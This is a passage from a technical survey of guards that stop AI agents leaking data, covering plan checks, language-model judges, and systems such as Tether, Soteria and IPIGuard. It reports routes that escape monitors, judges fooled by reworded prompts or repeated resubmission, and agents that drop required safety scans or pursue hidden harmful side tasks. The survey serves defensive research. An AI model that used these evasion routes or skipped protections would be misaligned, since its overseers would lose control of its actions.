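3. The system runs the program in an isolated environment.
4. Another model examines the program for security flaws and gives the final verdict on the agent's actions. If the program is flawed, the model gets up to three attempts to repair it before the system discards it.
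5. If the actions are unsafe, an optional model rewrites the whole sequence, trying to keep the user's goal.

For Plan A, such a program might test whether an upload contains a file made from payroll data. The program would be a flow rule that a model wrote, and the library could apply it to later plans.

Yang and colleagues tested the library on 252 records from R-Judge, using GPT-4o. Adding the programs raised the share of unsafe cases the model caught from 98.1% to 98.7%, the share of its alarms that were correct from 62.6% to 74.3%, and its overall accuracy from 62.7% to 78.2%. The programs mainly reduced false alarms, a problem GPT-5 also had on Pre-Exec Bench. However, EVOLVE had built the library while working through those same 252 records, so the gain on new cases could be smaller.

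The programs also need checking. On average, more than 20% of the programs that DeepSeek and GPT-4o first wrote contained security flaws. For programming tasks with DeepSeek, the audit reduced the share from 44.8% to 8.2%. A language model counted the flawed programs, so these figures also depend on its judgement.

The evidence for rewriting plans is weaker. Yang and colleagues give a few examples from a simulated home and a robot arm. In one, the user's plan puts a phone in a microwave, and EVOLVE has the agent put it on a table instead. This is safe, but it is doubtful that the user wanted the phone on a table. In another, the robot arm moves an obstacle out of the way before carrying a knife along the same path, which achieves the original goal. The main tests measure how well EVOLVE recognises unsafe actions, not how often a rewritten plan still does what the user wanted.

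A rewritten Plan A has the same problem. If the model replaces the upload with a local save, nobody outside receives the file, but a user with a legitimate reason to send it may believe the agent sent it. The guard should show the user what changed and run the new plan through every fixed rule again.

### Unreliable verdicts and how to contain them

A judge's verdict can depend on which language model it uses. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the F1 score of one guard, GuardAgent, ranged from 0.34 to 0.77 depending on the model. F1 combines the share of risky cases caught with the share of alarms that were right, and its maximum is 1. The same model can also give different verdicts on the same plan in repeated runs. GPT-5's overall accuracy on Pre-Exec Bench varied by only about 0.3 points between runs, but individual plans could still pass in one run and fail in the next. An agent allowed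 to resubmit a rejected plan could eventually get it approved.

The text a judge reads can also mislead it, for the same reason planted instructions mislead agents. Yang and colleagues reworded 50 risky cases in several ways designed to get past a model's safety training. One prompt-only judge fell from 88% to 64% accuracy under one kind of rewording, while EVOLVE scored 94%. Since all 50 cases were risky, a judge that flagged everything would have scored 100%, so the test measures resistance to persuasion, not overall judgement.

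A judge also can't guarantee that it will catch a risky plan. The flow rule will reject Plan A every time if the labels and the record of steps are correct, but a judge that caught 97.3% of risky plans in a benchmark may miss the next one, and nobody can predict which plans it will miss.

The usual response is to apply fixed rules first. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) builds rules into the tools wherever software can enforce a requirement. For example, an airline's cancellation tool checks that the ticket belongs to the user. But *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out that systems such as *VeriGuard* need people to write precise specifications. A judge is most useful for cases that the specifications don't cover.

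The order in which the judge and the rules run matters less than which can overrule the other. If the judge can reject a plan that the rules accept, but can't approve one that they reject, an attacker who fools the judge is still limited to what the rules allow. But the judge also can't approve harmless plans that a rule blocks, such as Plan C under the order rule. It could recommend an exception, but a person would have to approve it.

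Structured input reduces the text that an attacker can use. The guard can give the judge the user's request and a parser's record of tools, paths, hosts and labels instead of the agent's own description. File names and message texts can still contain instructions. Safiron's adapter also produces structured input, but it is itself a language model that reads the agent's text.

For unclear cases, the guard can ask a person. This works only if the judge raises few false alarms, because people who see too many will start approving everything. The person also needs more than the judge's explanation, since even Safiron misclassified the type of risk in about a third of the risky plans it caught. For Plan A, the guard should show the three steps that connect payroll.csv to files.example.net, so that the person can check the explanation against the plan.

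## What runs but is not declared

Order rules, flow rules, model checkers and language-model judges all work from the plan's record of each step. If the record leaves something out, they can pass a leak while working exactly as designed. Five kinds of information are often missing:

| Missing information | Example | Where a guard could find it |
|---|---|---|
| What a script or command does | Plan E runs build.py without declaring reads, writes or hosts | In the script's effects when it runs |
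| A value chosen at run time | A plan uploads "the newest file in /work/out" | In the arguments, just before the step runs |
| The account behind a host | Plan F uploads the payroll summary to an approved storage host | In the contents of the request |
| The sensitivity of unlabelled content | Somebody has pasted salaries into /work/notes.txt | In the file itself |
| Actions that never reach the guard | A program keeps running after its step has ended | In the operating system |

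Closing any of these gaps requires information that isn't in the plan. In most cases, the guard has to get it by observing the step as it runs.

### Why a command's text doesn't settle what it does

*Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) compares an agent's tools with system calls, which ordinary programs use to have the operating system open a file or a connection. Software can analyse a system call in advance because its format is fixed and its side effects are documented. An agent's tools are described only in natural language, and MCP guarantees nothing about what happens when a tool runs.

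Shell commands are especially hard to analyze before they run, as Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues explain in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*. The shell fills in variables and wildcards while it runs, so the names of files, and even of the programs to start, may not be known until then. Shell scripts do most of their work by calling other programs, and the script's text doesn't show what those programs do. The outcome also depends on the environment, such as the current directory.

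In 2015, for example, a bug in the updater for Steam, Valve's game store, deleted entire file systems. The script worked out which folder it was in and later deleted everything in that folder. If a user started it from inside the folder, the name came out empty and the delete command applied to the whole disk, though its text was the same as in a normal run.

Software can predict some of these effects. Lazarek and colleagues built SaSh, which simulates a script using symbols for unknown values and a short specification of what each external command does. SaSh found 115 of 116 documented bugs in 61 real scripts, while a popular checker that looks for suspicious text patterns found 42. SaSh raised no false alarms about those bugs in the corrected scripts.

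But SaSh is meant to find mistakes, not leaks. To avoid warning about nearly every script, it assumes that commands generally succeed and that nobody has set up the environment to cause harm. It also depends on command specifications. Because build.py is a Python program, SaSh would need a specification of what build.py reads, writes and contacts, which Plan E lacks.

Guards that check tool calls have the same problem. *ActPlane* (2026), which presents a control built into the operating system, notes that these guards observe the request that starts a tool but not the tool's effects on the system.

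### Why a trial run can be the leak

If the guard runs the command to see what it does, the command may change the system or send data out before the guard can intervene, as Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tether*. For example, if build.py uploads the payroll, a trial run would leak it.

File changes are easier to take back than sent data. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Try, a tool that runs a command on a temporary layer over the real file system. The command can read the existing files, but all its changes go into the layer. Try then lists the changes, and the user decides which to keep. If a faulty clean-up script tried to wipe a disk, Try would list the deletions and apply them only if the user confirmed.

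Discarding the layer can't undo an upload the command has already made. Try can cut off the network, but that would also break a harmless build that downloads a library. Lamprou and colleagues designed Try to protect against accidents, not malicious programs that attempt to get around it.

### How Tether holds effects back

Tether, which Sistla and colleagues built at Google and Google DeepMind, adds control of the network and a policy to this idea. Whenever the agent proposes a command, Tether does the following:

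1. **Run it in a disposable copy.** As with Try, the command's changes go into a temporary layer and the real files stay as they are.
2. **Trace its system calls.** Tether records which files the command reads and writes, and follows any further programs it starts.
3. **Hold its network requests.** All outgoing traffic goes through a local proxy, which stops each request before it leaves the machine.
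4. **Infer abstract actions.** Tether translates what may be thousands of system calls into 11 kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload.
5. **Apply the policy and update the labels.** The policy allows or denies each action based on the labels of the files and the agent's context.
6. **Commit or discard.** If the policy allows everything, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise, it throws them away.

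A command often needs a reply from a host before it can continue, so Tether can't hold every request until the command finishes. It decides on each request based on what the command has done so far.

The labels spread much as they do under the flow rule, but Tether works out the links between files from observed effects instead of the plan's `reads`, `writes` and `uses` fields:

| What the command does | Inferred action | Effect on labels |
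|---|---|---|
| Reads a file and shows output to the agent | Read | The context gains the file's label |
| Reads one file and writes another | Copy | The new file gets the old file's label |
| Reads several files and writes one | Concatenate | The new file gets the join of their labels |
| Writes a file without reading any | Write | The file gains the context label |
| Reads a file and contacts a host | Upload | None |
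| Contacts a host without reading a file | Send | None |

For Plan E, Tether would run build.py, record what it does and base its decision on that behavior, so the plan's empty record doesn't matter. If the script reads payroll.csv and then contacts files.example.net, Tether infers an upload of a Sensitive file, drops the request and discards the script's other changes. If it reads only public source code and writes a program, Tether commits the result.

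### The same upload, allowed and then denied

Sistla and colleagues illustrate the label updates with a company's inventory, data/servers.csv, which is Sensitive. The agent may read it and may upload harmless status reports to api.github.com, but the inventory must not go there. The agent proposes three commands:

| Command | Label of scratch/report.txt beforehand | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload scratch/report.txt to api.github.com | Public | Allow |
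| Copy data/servers.csv to scratch/report.txt | Public | Allow, and mark the report Sensitive |
| Upload scratch/report.txt to api.github.com | Sensitive | Deny |

The two upload commands are identical, but Tether's decision depends on what happened to the file between them. Tether still denies the upload if the agent first copies the inventory through a temporary file. It allows the agent to upload a copy of a public template.

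Tools that keep a log of past events instead of labels have trouble with such chains. Sistla and colleagues wrote the same policy in Dogwood, a rule language from Amazon Web Services, and needed separate rules for one, two and three copies. The number of patterns also grows with the number of ways to copy, so with five ways, chains of up to three copies would need 155 patterns (5 + 25 + 125).

The example uses a simplified rule that checks only the file's label. Tether's full policy also checks the context label. It would reject Plan C because counting the payroll's rows exposes the agent to output from a program that read a Sensitive file.

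Tether's policies are written in Lean, a language whose software can check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved that seven properties of their test policy hold for any sequence of allowed actions, however long. One property is that Sensitive data can reach only local hosts and the application's own services. A language model helps write the proofs, but Lean checks them and rejects any that are wrong. Like CaMeLoT's proofs, these cover only the formal model, so data could still leak if Tether misreads a system call and misses that data was copied.

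### Results on recorded agent runs

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on two benchmarks of recorded runs. In MonitoringBenchHonest, agents administer Linux systems, and in LinuxArena they work on software in ten simulated production environments. The agent does only its main task in the harmless runs and also pursues a hidden side task in the harmful ones.

The comparison is with Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature in which a second language model reviews commands before they run. The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5. It was tested first with Auto Mode's default rules, then with Tether's policy and each task's lists of files and hosts added to its instructions.

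| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
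| LinuxArena | Auto Mode, default | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |
| Both | Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Both | Auto Mode, default | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Both | Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Most of Tether's advantage comes from MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy missed only two harmful runs and blocked a third as many harmless runs as Tether. But neither version of Auto Mode detected attacks inside scripts, because the command line doesn't show what a script does. Auto Mode could also give different verdicts on the same run.

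Sistla and colleagues selected the runs in a way that favours Tether. They left out runs that needed outside services they couldn't imitate and runs they couldn't replay to the end. From the rest, they kept only those in which every action ran in the foreground, Tether could record it, and Tether had a model of what it meant. The perfect score therefore applies to harm that Tether is built to recognise.

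They also developed the policy on runs from the benchmarks. A language model proposed rules, they tested the rules on recorded runs, and they repeated this until the policy kept its proven properties without blocking too much harmless work. The final version has 24 rules that are the same for every task. It also has labels and allowed hosts, which they set for each task from the description of the main task, without using the side tasks. Even so, an organisation's first policy would probably make more mistakes than this one.

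The runs were recordings, so the agents couldn't react when Tether blocked something. The test therefore doesn't show how often an agent would have finished its work another way or found another way to do harm. It also gives no separate figure for data leaks, and the policy covers other kinds of harm, including changes to protected system files and attempts to gain administrator rights.

Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files, such as those made while installing software. Another seven contacted hosts that the task description didn't mention. Sistla and colleagues regard these blocks as justified and suggest that Tether could ask a person instead of blocking the run. The other 17 blocks were mistakes, in which a command such as a text search across the whole disk opened secret files and Tether treated the agent as having read them.

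If one run in 1,000 were harmful, Tether's error rates would produce about 46 wrong blocks for each correct one.

### What still needs judgement

Sistla and colleagues also examined the replayable runs they had left out of the main test. Of these, 28.2% in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena would need a person or a language model to judge the content. For example, an agent may make a harmful change to code in a file it has permission to edit. Every read and write follows the rules, so only a reader who understands the code could notice the harm.

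Another 36.3% and 71.5% involved background processes or databases. Tether can detect these and block them or ask a person, but it can't yet follow data through them. If a Sensitive table goes into a database and a later query retrieves one column, Tether has no label for that column. Blocking all database use would also stop a lot of ordinary software work.

Tether handles values chosen at run time well because they exist by the time it decides. If a plan uploads "the newest file in /work/out", Tether checks the file that the command actually opens.

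Unlabelled content remains a problem because Tether's test policy treats a file as Public if no rule matches its name. If /work/notes.txt contained salaries, Tether would record its upload correctly but still allow it. If Tether treated unknown files as Sensitive, the context label would make it refuse most later uploads. A language model could read the files and suggest labels, but the guarantee would then depend on those labels being correct.

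Observation doesn't automatically solve Plan F either. Tether's test policy names hosts, not accounts, so if the organisation allows Sensitive data to go to its storage provider, the policy accepts an upload to any account there. The proxy can record a request's address, headers and body, which may include the account. But most web traffic is encrypted, and the current version decrypts it only for the imitation services in the tests. To check Plan F, the guard therefore needs either a proxy that can decrypt the traffic or a trusted gateway that adds the recipient, as in *SecureClaw*.

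### What observation costs

System calls show that a program read one file and wrote another, but not whether any of the first file's contents ended up in the second. Tether assumes they did. If a script reads payroll.csv only to check the date and then writes a public notice, Tether labels the notice Sensitive. This assumption keeps Tether from missing flows between files it tracks, but it gives some files stricter labels than their contents justify. A plan with accurate `uses` fields can be more precise, because it states which results the notice depends on.

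Observation also takes time. Sistla and colleagues report that their tracing program slowed the experiments and recommend a faster replacement, but they don't give timings. Measurements of Try give some idea of the slowdown. Lamprou and colleagues report that it took 1.0 to 8.3 times as long as the bare command, but two dry runs in their results took about 70 and 83 times as long. Setting up the temporary layer probably accounts for most of that, since it takes roughly the same time for a short command as for a long one.

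The larger difference from a plan check is that Tether, like CaMeL, approves or rejects one step at a time, so it might find the problem in a long plan only at the last step. By then it may have committed the earlier file changes and forwarded requests that nobody can take back.

Try can save a command's changes without applying them, then run the next command as though they had taken effect. A guard could rehearse a whole plan this way and commit the changes only if every step passed. This would work for steps that only use files, but if a later step needs a reply from an outside host, the guard has to send the request or end the rehearsal there. Neither paper tests a rehearsal of a complete agent plan.

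### Actions that never reach the guard

A control can check only the actions that pass through it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the goal as complete mediation, in which every way of performing an operation is subject to a security check. This is difficult for agents because their tools range from simple commands to shells, interpreters and online services, and a rule written for one level may be impossible to enforce at another. For example, an operating system can stop a program from writing to a folder, but it can't identify which customer a message is about.

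Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, measured which actions common controls check at all. They first listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and worked out which routes a control would cover from different positions. By this analysis, five routes escape every control outside the kernel, the core of the operating system:

- operations that the agent's own software performs directly
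- traffic through helper programs on the same machine
- jobs handed to a scheduler
- background processes that outlive the step
- requests that a tool server sends back to the agent

They then replayed 15 fixed actions without a language model and compared each control's log with that of a sensor in the kernel. Seven of the actions were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started programs, accessed credentials or contacted the network directly. An action counted as checked if the control made a decision about it, bypassed if it took effect without a decision, and prevented if something other than the policy blocked it, such as a closed network.

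| Position of the control | Seven tool calls | Eight other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tool calls over the network | Checked only if sent over the network | All bypassed |
| Same gateway, other network traffic blocked | Checked only if sent over the network | Two prevented, six bypassed |
| Gateway that also handles local tool calls, other network traffic blocked | All checked | Two prevented, six bypassed |
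| Inside the agent's software, with or without a gateway | All checked | All bypassed |
| In the kernel (ActPlane) | All bypassed | Seven checked, one bypassed |

Adding a gateway to the checks inside the agent's software gave the gateway's operator more detail about tool calls but didn't bring any more actions under control. ActPlane covered almost exactly the actions that those checks missed. ActPlane and the checks inside the agent's software would together have checked 14 of the 15 actions, though Toyoda and colleagues didn't run that combination.

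A kernel control can record that a program opened a file or contacted an address, but not which tool call caused it or what the data meant. It also records activity from unrelated programs. ActPlane was also hard to deploy because it loaded on only one of the three kernel versions tested.

The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 routes, so the findings about schedulers, background processes and most of the other routes come from analysis, not measurement. "Checked" means only that a control made a decision, so a control that approved every leak would still count as having checked them all.

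A guard for whole plans can also check only what the agent's software submits. If a background process uploads the payroll after the plan's last step, the plan contains no step for that upload. Tether pauses background processes for this reason, but it too can trace only the commands that the agent's software sends it.

Blocking all network traffic outside the gateway is a simpler defence against leaks. In guardscope's tests, it prevented both direct network actions without any labels or knowledge of which program made the request. Data can then leave only through the gateway, where the guard can compare each request with the plan.

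## Keeping execution to the approved plan

Every check on a whole plan depends on the agent running only the steps the guard checked. A script such as build.py breaks this condition by doing more than the plan declares. An agent can also break it by choosing different steps after a tool returns a result, filling in a value after the check, or using a file that has changed since then.

### How a run departs from its plan

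Many agents write a plan and then don't follow it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three open models write a plan and then work as ReAct agents with the plan in their instructions. A run counted as following the plan if it contained all the declared steps in order. On benchmarks for simulated household tasks, web navigation and software repair, between 12% and 45% of runs followed the plan, depending on the model and benchmark. (The paper's summary gives 22% as the lower end, but its detailed results include lower figures.) On a fourth benchmark, WebArena, the range was 42% to 68%. Agents followed longer plans much less often. For DeepSeek-V4 on the web navigation tasks, the share fell from 73.3% for the shortest plans to 5.9% for plans of more than ten steps.

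Most of these departures were probably harmless, and the study measured success at ordinary tasks, not security. But its test doesn't check for extra actions between the declared steps, so an agent that ran all of Plan B and also read the payroll file would count as having followed its plan.

Agents often have a good reason to change a plan, such as when a tool fails. Some systems therefore add a re-planner. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* describes this as a model call after each step that can continue with the plan, replace it or end the task.

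The new plan may reach the same goal without the original precautions. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, give the example of an agent that must scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent may upload the report anyway with another tool. They tested seven models in 756 runs. When a protective step failed, the agent continued without the protection in 41 of the 249 runs that ended normally, compared with 9 of 247 when a random step failed. In 39 of these 50 runs the agent still completed the task, so checking only the result would have missed the problem.

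A plan can also leave a value, such as an email address, blank for an earlier step to fill in. The guard then approves the step without knowing the recipient, and planted text could change who that is.

A file may change even if the plan stays the same. Suppose the guard approves Plan B, and a colleague then pastes salaries into changelog.md before the agent reads it. The path, label and steps still match the approved plan, but the upload leaks the salaries. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 AgentDojo tasks with at least two tool calls and found that in 56, a later call relied on something an earlier call had read. They tried rewriting the user's request, flagging risky pairs of calls, and fusing such pairs into a single operation. Together, these reduced the share of runs with a weakness from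 12% to 8%. Fusing cut the average gap between the two calls from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

The gap between checking a plan and running a step can be far longer than two seconds. If a person approves a plan in the morning, its last step may run in the afternoon. There is little research on this problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, lists only two papers on it in agents, one by Lilienthal and Hong and one on browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its action.

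### Holding the agent to what the guard approved

The strictest remedy is to have ordinary software run the plan instead of the agent. SPA's interpreter can't add, remove or reorder steps, and Girrens and Wang also keep all results away from the planner, so it can't revise the plan. CaMeL's interpreter likewise runs one fixed program. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) leaves more to the model, which proposes each action as the task proceeds, but an action can run only if it is the first one in the validated plan.

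Enforcing a plan's structure can also help an agent complete its tasks. When Oota and colleagues replaced the general ReAct loop with software built for each type of plan, the success rate rose from 48% to 92% on household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repair. Some of this software revised the plan during execution or tried several plans and kept the best result, so the gain doesn't come from fixed plans alone.

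An approval also has to identify exactly what it covers. *ADF-EA* (2026), a system for agents that control devices, ties each approval to one plan and one occurrence of an action. If the target, a parameter or the required capability changes, the action has to pass the checks again. A guard for files can also tie an approval to a file's contents by storing a fingerprint, a short code calculated from them. If changelog.md has a different fingerprint when the agent reads it, the guard stops the plan. The guard should give the agent the same copy it compared, so that the contents can't change between the comparison and the read.

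Another remedy is to limit the run's permissions to the paths and hosts that the plan declares. For Plan B, the operating system would only let the agent read changelog.md, write summary.txt and contact files.example.net. These limits also apply to scripts with undeclared effects, so they couldn't open payroll.csv either. However, a list of permissions doesn't specify which data may go where. Plan C needs to read the payroll and contact files.example.net, so an agent with Plan C's permissions could upload the payroll instead of the changelog.

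If the system allows changes to the approved plan, the guard has to check the plan again after each one. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, the sequence formed by any inserted steps and the rest of the plan must pass the same test as the original.

Ma and colleagues built ARGUS, a system that enforces required protections while an agent carries out its plan. It stores the requirements separately from the plan, so the agent can't drop one by replanning. It also ties evidence to a particular version of a file, so a scan no longer counts once somebody edits the file. ARGUS tests a new plan in an isolated environment, then checks the requirements again just before each sensitive action, because somebody may have withdrawn an authorisation. In a separate test of 864 runs, all 97 violations occurred in the third of runs without enforcement. When services failed, helping the agent find a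 safe alternative instead of only blocking it raised one model's rate of properly protected completions by 22.2 percentage points. Other models benefited less.

### Plan B and an unexpected payroll read

Suppose the guard has approved Plan B, and the agent then asks to read /work/payroll.csv. An interpreter that runs only the approved program refuses, because Plan B has no such step. Permissions limited to Plan B's files have the same effect. If the system accepts revised plans, the answer depends on when the agent asks and what it still intends to do:

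| When the agent asks | Remaining plan | Flow rule | Flow rule with context label |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading changelog.md | Read payroll.csv; write summary.txt from both files; upload it | Reject | Reject |
| After writing summary.txt | Read payroll.csv; upload summary.txt | Accept | Reject |
| After the upload | Read payroll.csv | Accept | Accept |

In the first case, the summary would contain payroll data, so the upload breaks the rule.

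In the second case, the agent wrote summary.txt before it read any salaries, so the file is safe to publish. The context label still blocks the upload. Blocking it isn't necessary to protect the file's contents if an interpreter restricts the agent to the upload the guard already approved and the agent can't rewrite the file first.

In the third case, nothing leaves the system after the read. But the guard has to carry the Sensitive context label over to the agent's next plan, or the agent could complete Plan D in two parts.

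An agent publishing a changelog has no clear reason to read the payroll, even if doing so passes a leak rule. The guard could ask the user before allowing the read.

### Soteria: a verified plan and a run-time monitor

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a proof about the whole plan with a check on every call as it runs. It needs two kinds of rules, which a language model drafts from policy documents and tool descriptions. People then correct the drafts, which took a few hours for each of three benchmarks.

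A tool contract states what must be true before a call and what the tool guarantees afterwards. A payment tool, for instance, may require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. A policy specification restricts the sequence of calls. An airline's rule that nobody may cancel a partly used ticket becomes:

```
for every call c that cancels a reservation,
there is an earlier call k that checks for flown flights, where
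    k.reservation = c.reservation
    k.result = true     (no flights flown)
```

Specifications can also require a value to come from a particular tool. For example, a refund amount must derive from the reservation record, so the agent can't make it up.

The agent writes its plan in a small language of states, tool calls and conditions. Soteria then uses Dafny, an automated program verifier, to prove three properties:

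1. Every tool call meets its contract's precondition, given what the plan has established by then.
2. The plan can't get stuck. Every state must be reachable, and wherever the plan branches, at least one condition must hold.
3. Every path through the plan satisfies every policy specification.

For the third property, Soteria builds a record that exists only for the proof. It numbers the steps, logs each call that a specification mentions, and tracks which tools' results contributed to each variable. The verifier must then prove that the specifications hold at every point where the plan can end. In the paper's example, a plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. The log contains a cancellation but no check for flown flights, so the proof fails before any tool runs.

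The planner receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. If no version passes completely, Soteria uses the best partly verified one and relies on the run-time monitor for the rest.

#### Sub-plans as tools

Standard procedures such as cancelling and refunding become sub-plans with their own contracts. A larger plan can call a sub-plan like a tool, and the verifier uses only the sub-plan's contract, not its internal steps. In a test with airline tasks, sub-plans reduced the median plan from 11 states to 8, and 65 of 68 plans passed within eight attempts, compared with 38 of 60 without sub-plans.

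This saves work, but it could hide a leak. If one sub-plan reads the payroll and another uploads a file, neither contains the whole chain, and the proof about the larger plan doesn't include their steps. The sub-plans' contracts would have to mention the Sensitive data, or the monitor would have to catch the upload.

#### What happens at run time

The agent may not follow the plan, so Soteria puts a monitor in front of every tool call. The monitor adds the proposed call to the record of calls so far and blocks it if the extended record would break a specification. If a tool returns a result that violates the tool's contract, the run stops, because the proof relied on that contract. At the end, the monitor also checks for required actions that never happened.

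In the guided mode, the agent sees the remaining steps as a flowchart but may make calls outside the plan if they break no rule. In the strict mode, it may make only the calls that the plan allows at that point. The strict mode would refuse the payroll read in the Plan B example. The guided mode would allow it unless a rule protected the file, but it could still block a later upload.

#### Results

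He and colleagues ran Soteria with four models on 207 tasks from an airline benchmark, a retail benchmark and Toolathlon, which includes file and document work. A run counted as a success only if the agent completed the task without breaking any specification. This table compares Soteria with the best result from any of the four alternatives, which were three existing run-time guards and no guard at all:

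| Model | Airline: best alternative / Soteria | Retail: best alternative / Soteria | Toolathlon: best alternative / Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% / 60.0% | 20.2% / 35.1% | 2.3% / 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% / 62.0% | 38.6% / 45.6% | 2.3% / 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% / 70.0% | 31.6% / 56.1% | 4.7% / 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% / 88.0% | 46.5% / 90.4% | 11.6% / 18.6% |

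Soteria had no violations in any of these runs, but this was largely guaranteed because the monitor enforces the same specifications used for scoring. He et al. also corrected some of those specifications while auditing the results.

Soteria's effect on task success varies, and a gain isn't guaranteed. On Toolathlon, Opus completed 30.2% of tasks without a guard, including those completed with violations, but only 18.6% with Soteria. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8% and the run-time guard AgentSpec averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

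Most of the improvement in task success came from the monitor, not from verifying the plan. With an unverified plan, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 44% and 32% of the airline tasks. Verification raised GPT-5.4-mini's rate to 46% and left Gemini's unchanged. Adding sub-plans raised the rates to 50% and 38%, and adding the monitor raised them to 60% and 62%. Planning increased the cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to about $0.80, but it made Toolathlon tasks cheaper because the agent wasted fewer steps.

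#### Could Soteria catch Plan A?

None of the 98 specifications in these tests concerns data leaks, but the language can express one that fits Plan A:

```
there is no read r, later write w and later upload u where
    r.path is Sensitive
    w.content depends on r.result
    u.path = w.path
```

This rule rejects Plan A and accepts Plans B and C, but it names only three steps, so a plan that makes another copy before the upload would pass. The proof also doesn't distinguish two calls to the same tool when it traces where a value came from, so if a plan reads both the payroll and the changelog but writes out only the changelog, the rule still rejects the upload. Soteria also rejects any plan that returns to an earlier state, while CaMeLoT can check loops.

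### Agents that choose one step at a time

A ReAct agent plans only one step at a time, but the guard can still check that step's arguments, permissions and data labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes the usual test, which compares the label of the agent's context with a limit for the tool, and each argument's label with a limit for that argument.

Like CaMeL, this doesn't stop Plan A until the upload. The context label also blocks the harmless upload in Plan C. Checking the full plan before any step runs can avoid both problems.

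Requiring a full plan makes an agent less useful, and *IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured by how much. In its system, the model draws up a graph of tool calls before it reads any outside data. Arguments that depend on earlier results start as "unknown", and the model fills them in during the run. The agent may also add query calls, which only read data, to the graph during the run, but it may not add command calls, which change something.

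Planted instructions can still lead the model to misuse a tool already in the plan, for instance by changing the recipient of a payment. If the model tries to follow such an instruction with an extra call, IPIGuard returns a fake confirmation without running the call. The model then goes back to filling in the arguments for the user's task.

An and colleagues tested versions of the system on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. The last column is for the benchmark's most effective kind of planted instruction:

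| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed graph | 52.58% | 42.13% | 3.18% |
| Fixed graph, fake confirmations | 51.55% | 49.76% | 0.32% |
| Added reads | 64.95% | 52.46% | 4.77% |
| Added reads, fake confirmations | 69.07% | 57.07% | 0.64% |

Without any defence, the same model completed 68.04% of tasks when there was no attack. A fixed graph lowered completion by about 15 percentage points, and letting the agent add reads recovered nearly all of that loss. In the main comparison, the complete system finished 67.01% of tasks and reduced the average attack success rate across four kinds of attack from 13.16% to 0.69%. It used about twice as many tokens and took twice as long. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and a newer one might write better plans and so lose less task completion.

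Added reads can leak data, although IPIGuard treats them as safe because they change nothing. If an agent running Plan B adds a read of payroll.csv, the salaries enter its context and can end up in any argument it hasn't filled in yet. In one of the paper's examples, an agent looking for a question about a coffee mug adds reads of three more chat channels, including one called "private". Nothing leaks because the text of its reply is already fixed, but a reply written after those reads could contain anything from those channels.

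Opening a web page can also send data out, since the address can contain text, as in Plan D. An and colleagues say that visits to an attacker's website have no real-world impact, which is true only if the address contains no private data. A leak guard could keep IPIGuard's added reads, but it would have to update the labels and recheck the rest of the graph after each one.

### Ending permissions with the step

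An agent that keeps permissions it no longer needs has more to misuse if it is diverted from its task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and argues that a system should check each access when it happens, instead of relying on a broad credential from the start of the task.

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures an agent's unneeded access during a task by counting the unneeded permissions it holds at each step and adding them up. Suppose a task has three steps, each needing a different permission: read a file, change a setting and send a message. If the agent holds all three permissions throughout, it has two unneeded ones at every step, for a total of six. If it receives each permission when it first needs it and then keeps it, it has zero unneeded permissions at the first step, one at the second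 and two at the third, for a total of three. If each permission ends with its step, the total is zero.

A simulation compared four policies on 12 workflows, which followed fixed steps without a model. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2 7B had to read, draft, send and archive an email. Its 24 runs covered each policy with and without an attack, on three random seeds. In the attack, after the agent had sent the approved email, a planted delivery receipt contained an instruction to send a second email to an outside address.

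| Policy | Unneeded access in simulation | Part left over after last use | Planted email sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 117.33 | 13.00 | 3 of 3 |
| All the task's permissions from the start | 26.00 | 13.00 | 3 of 3 |
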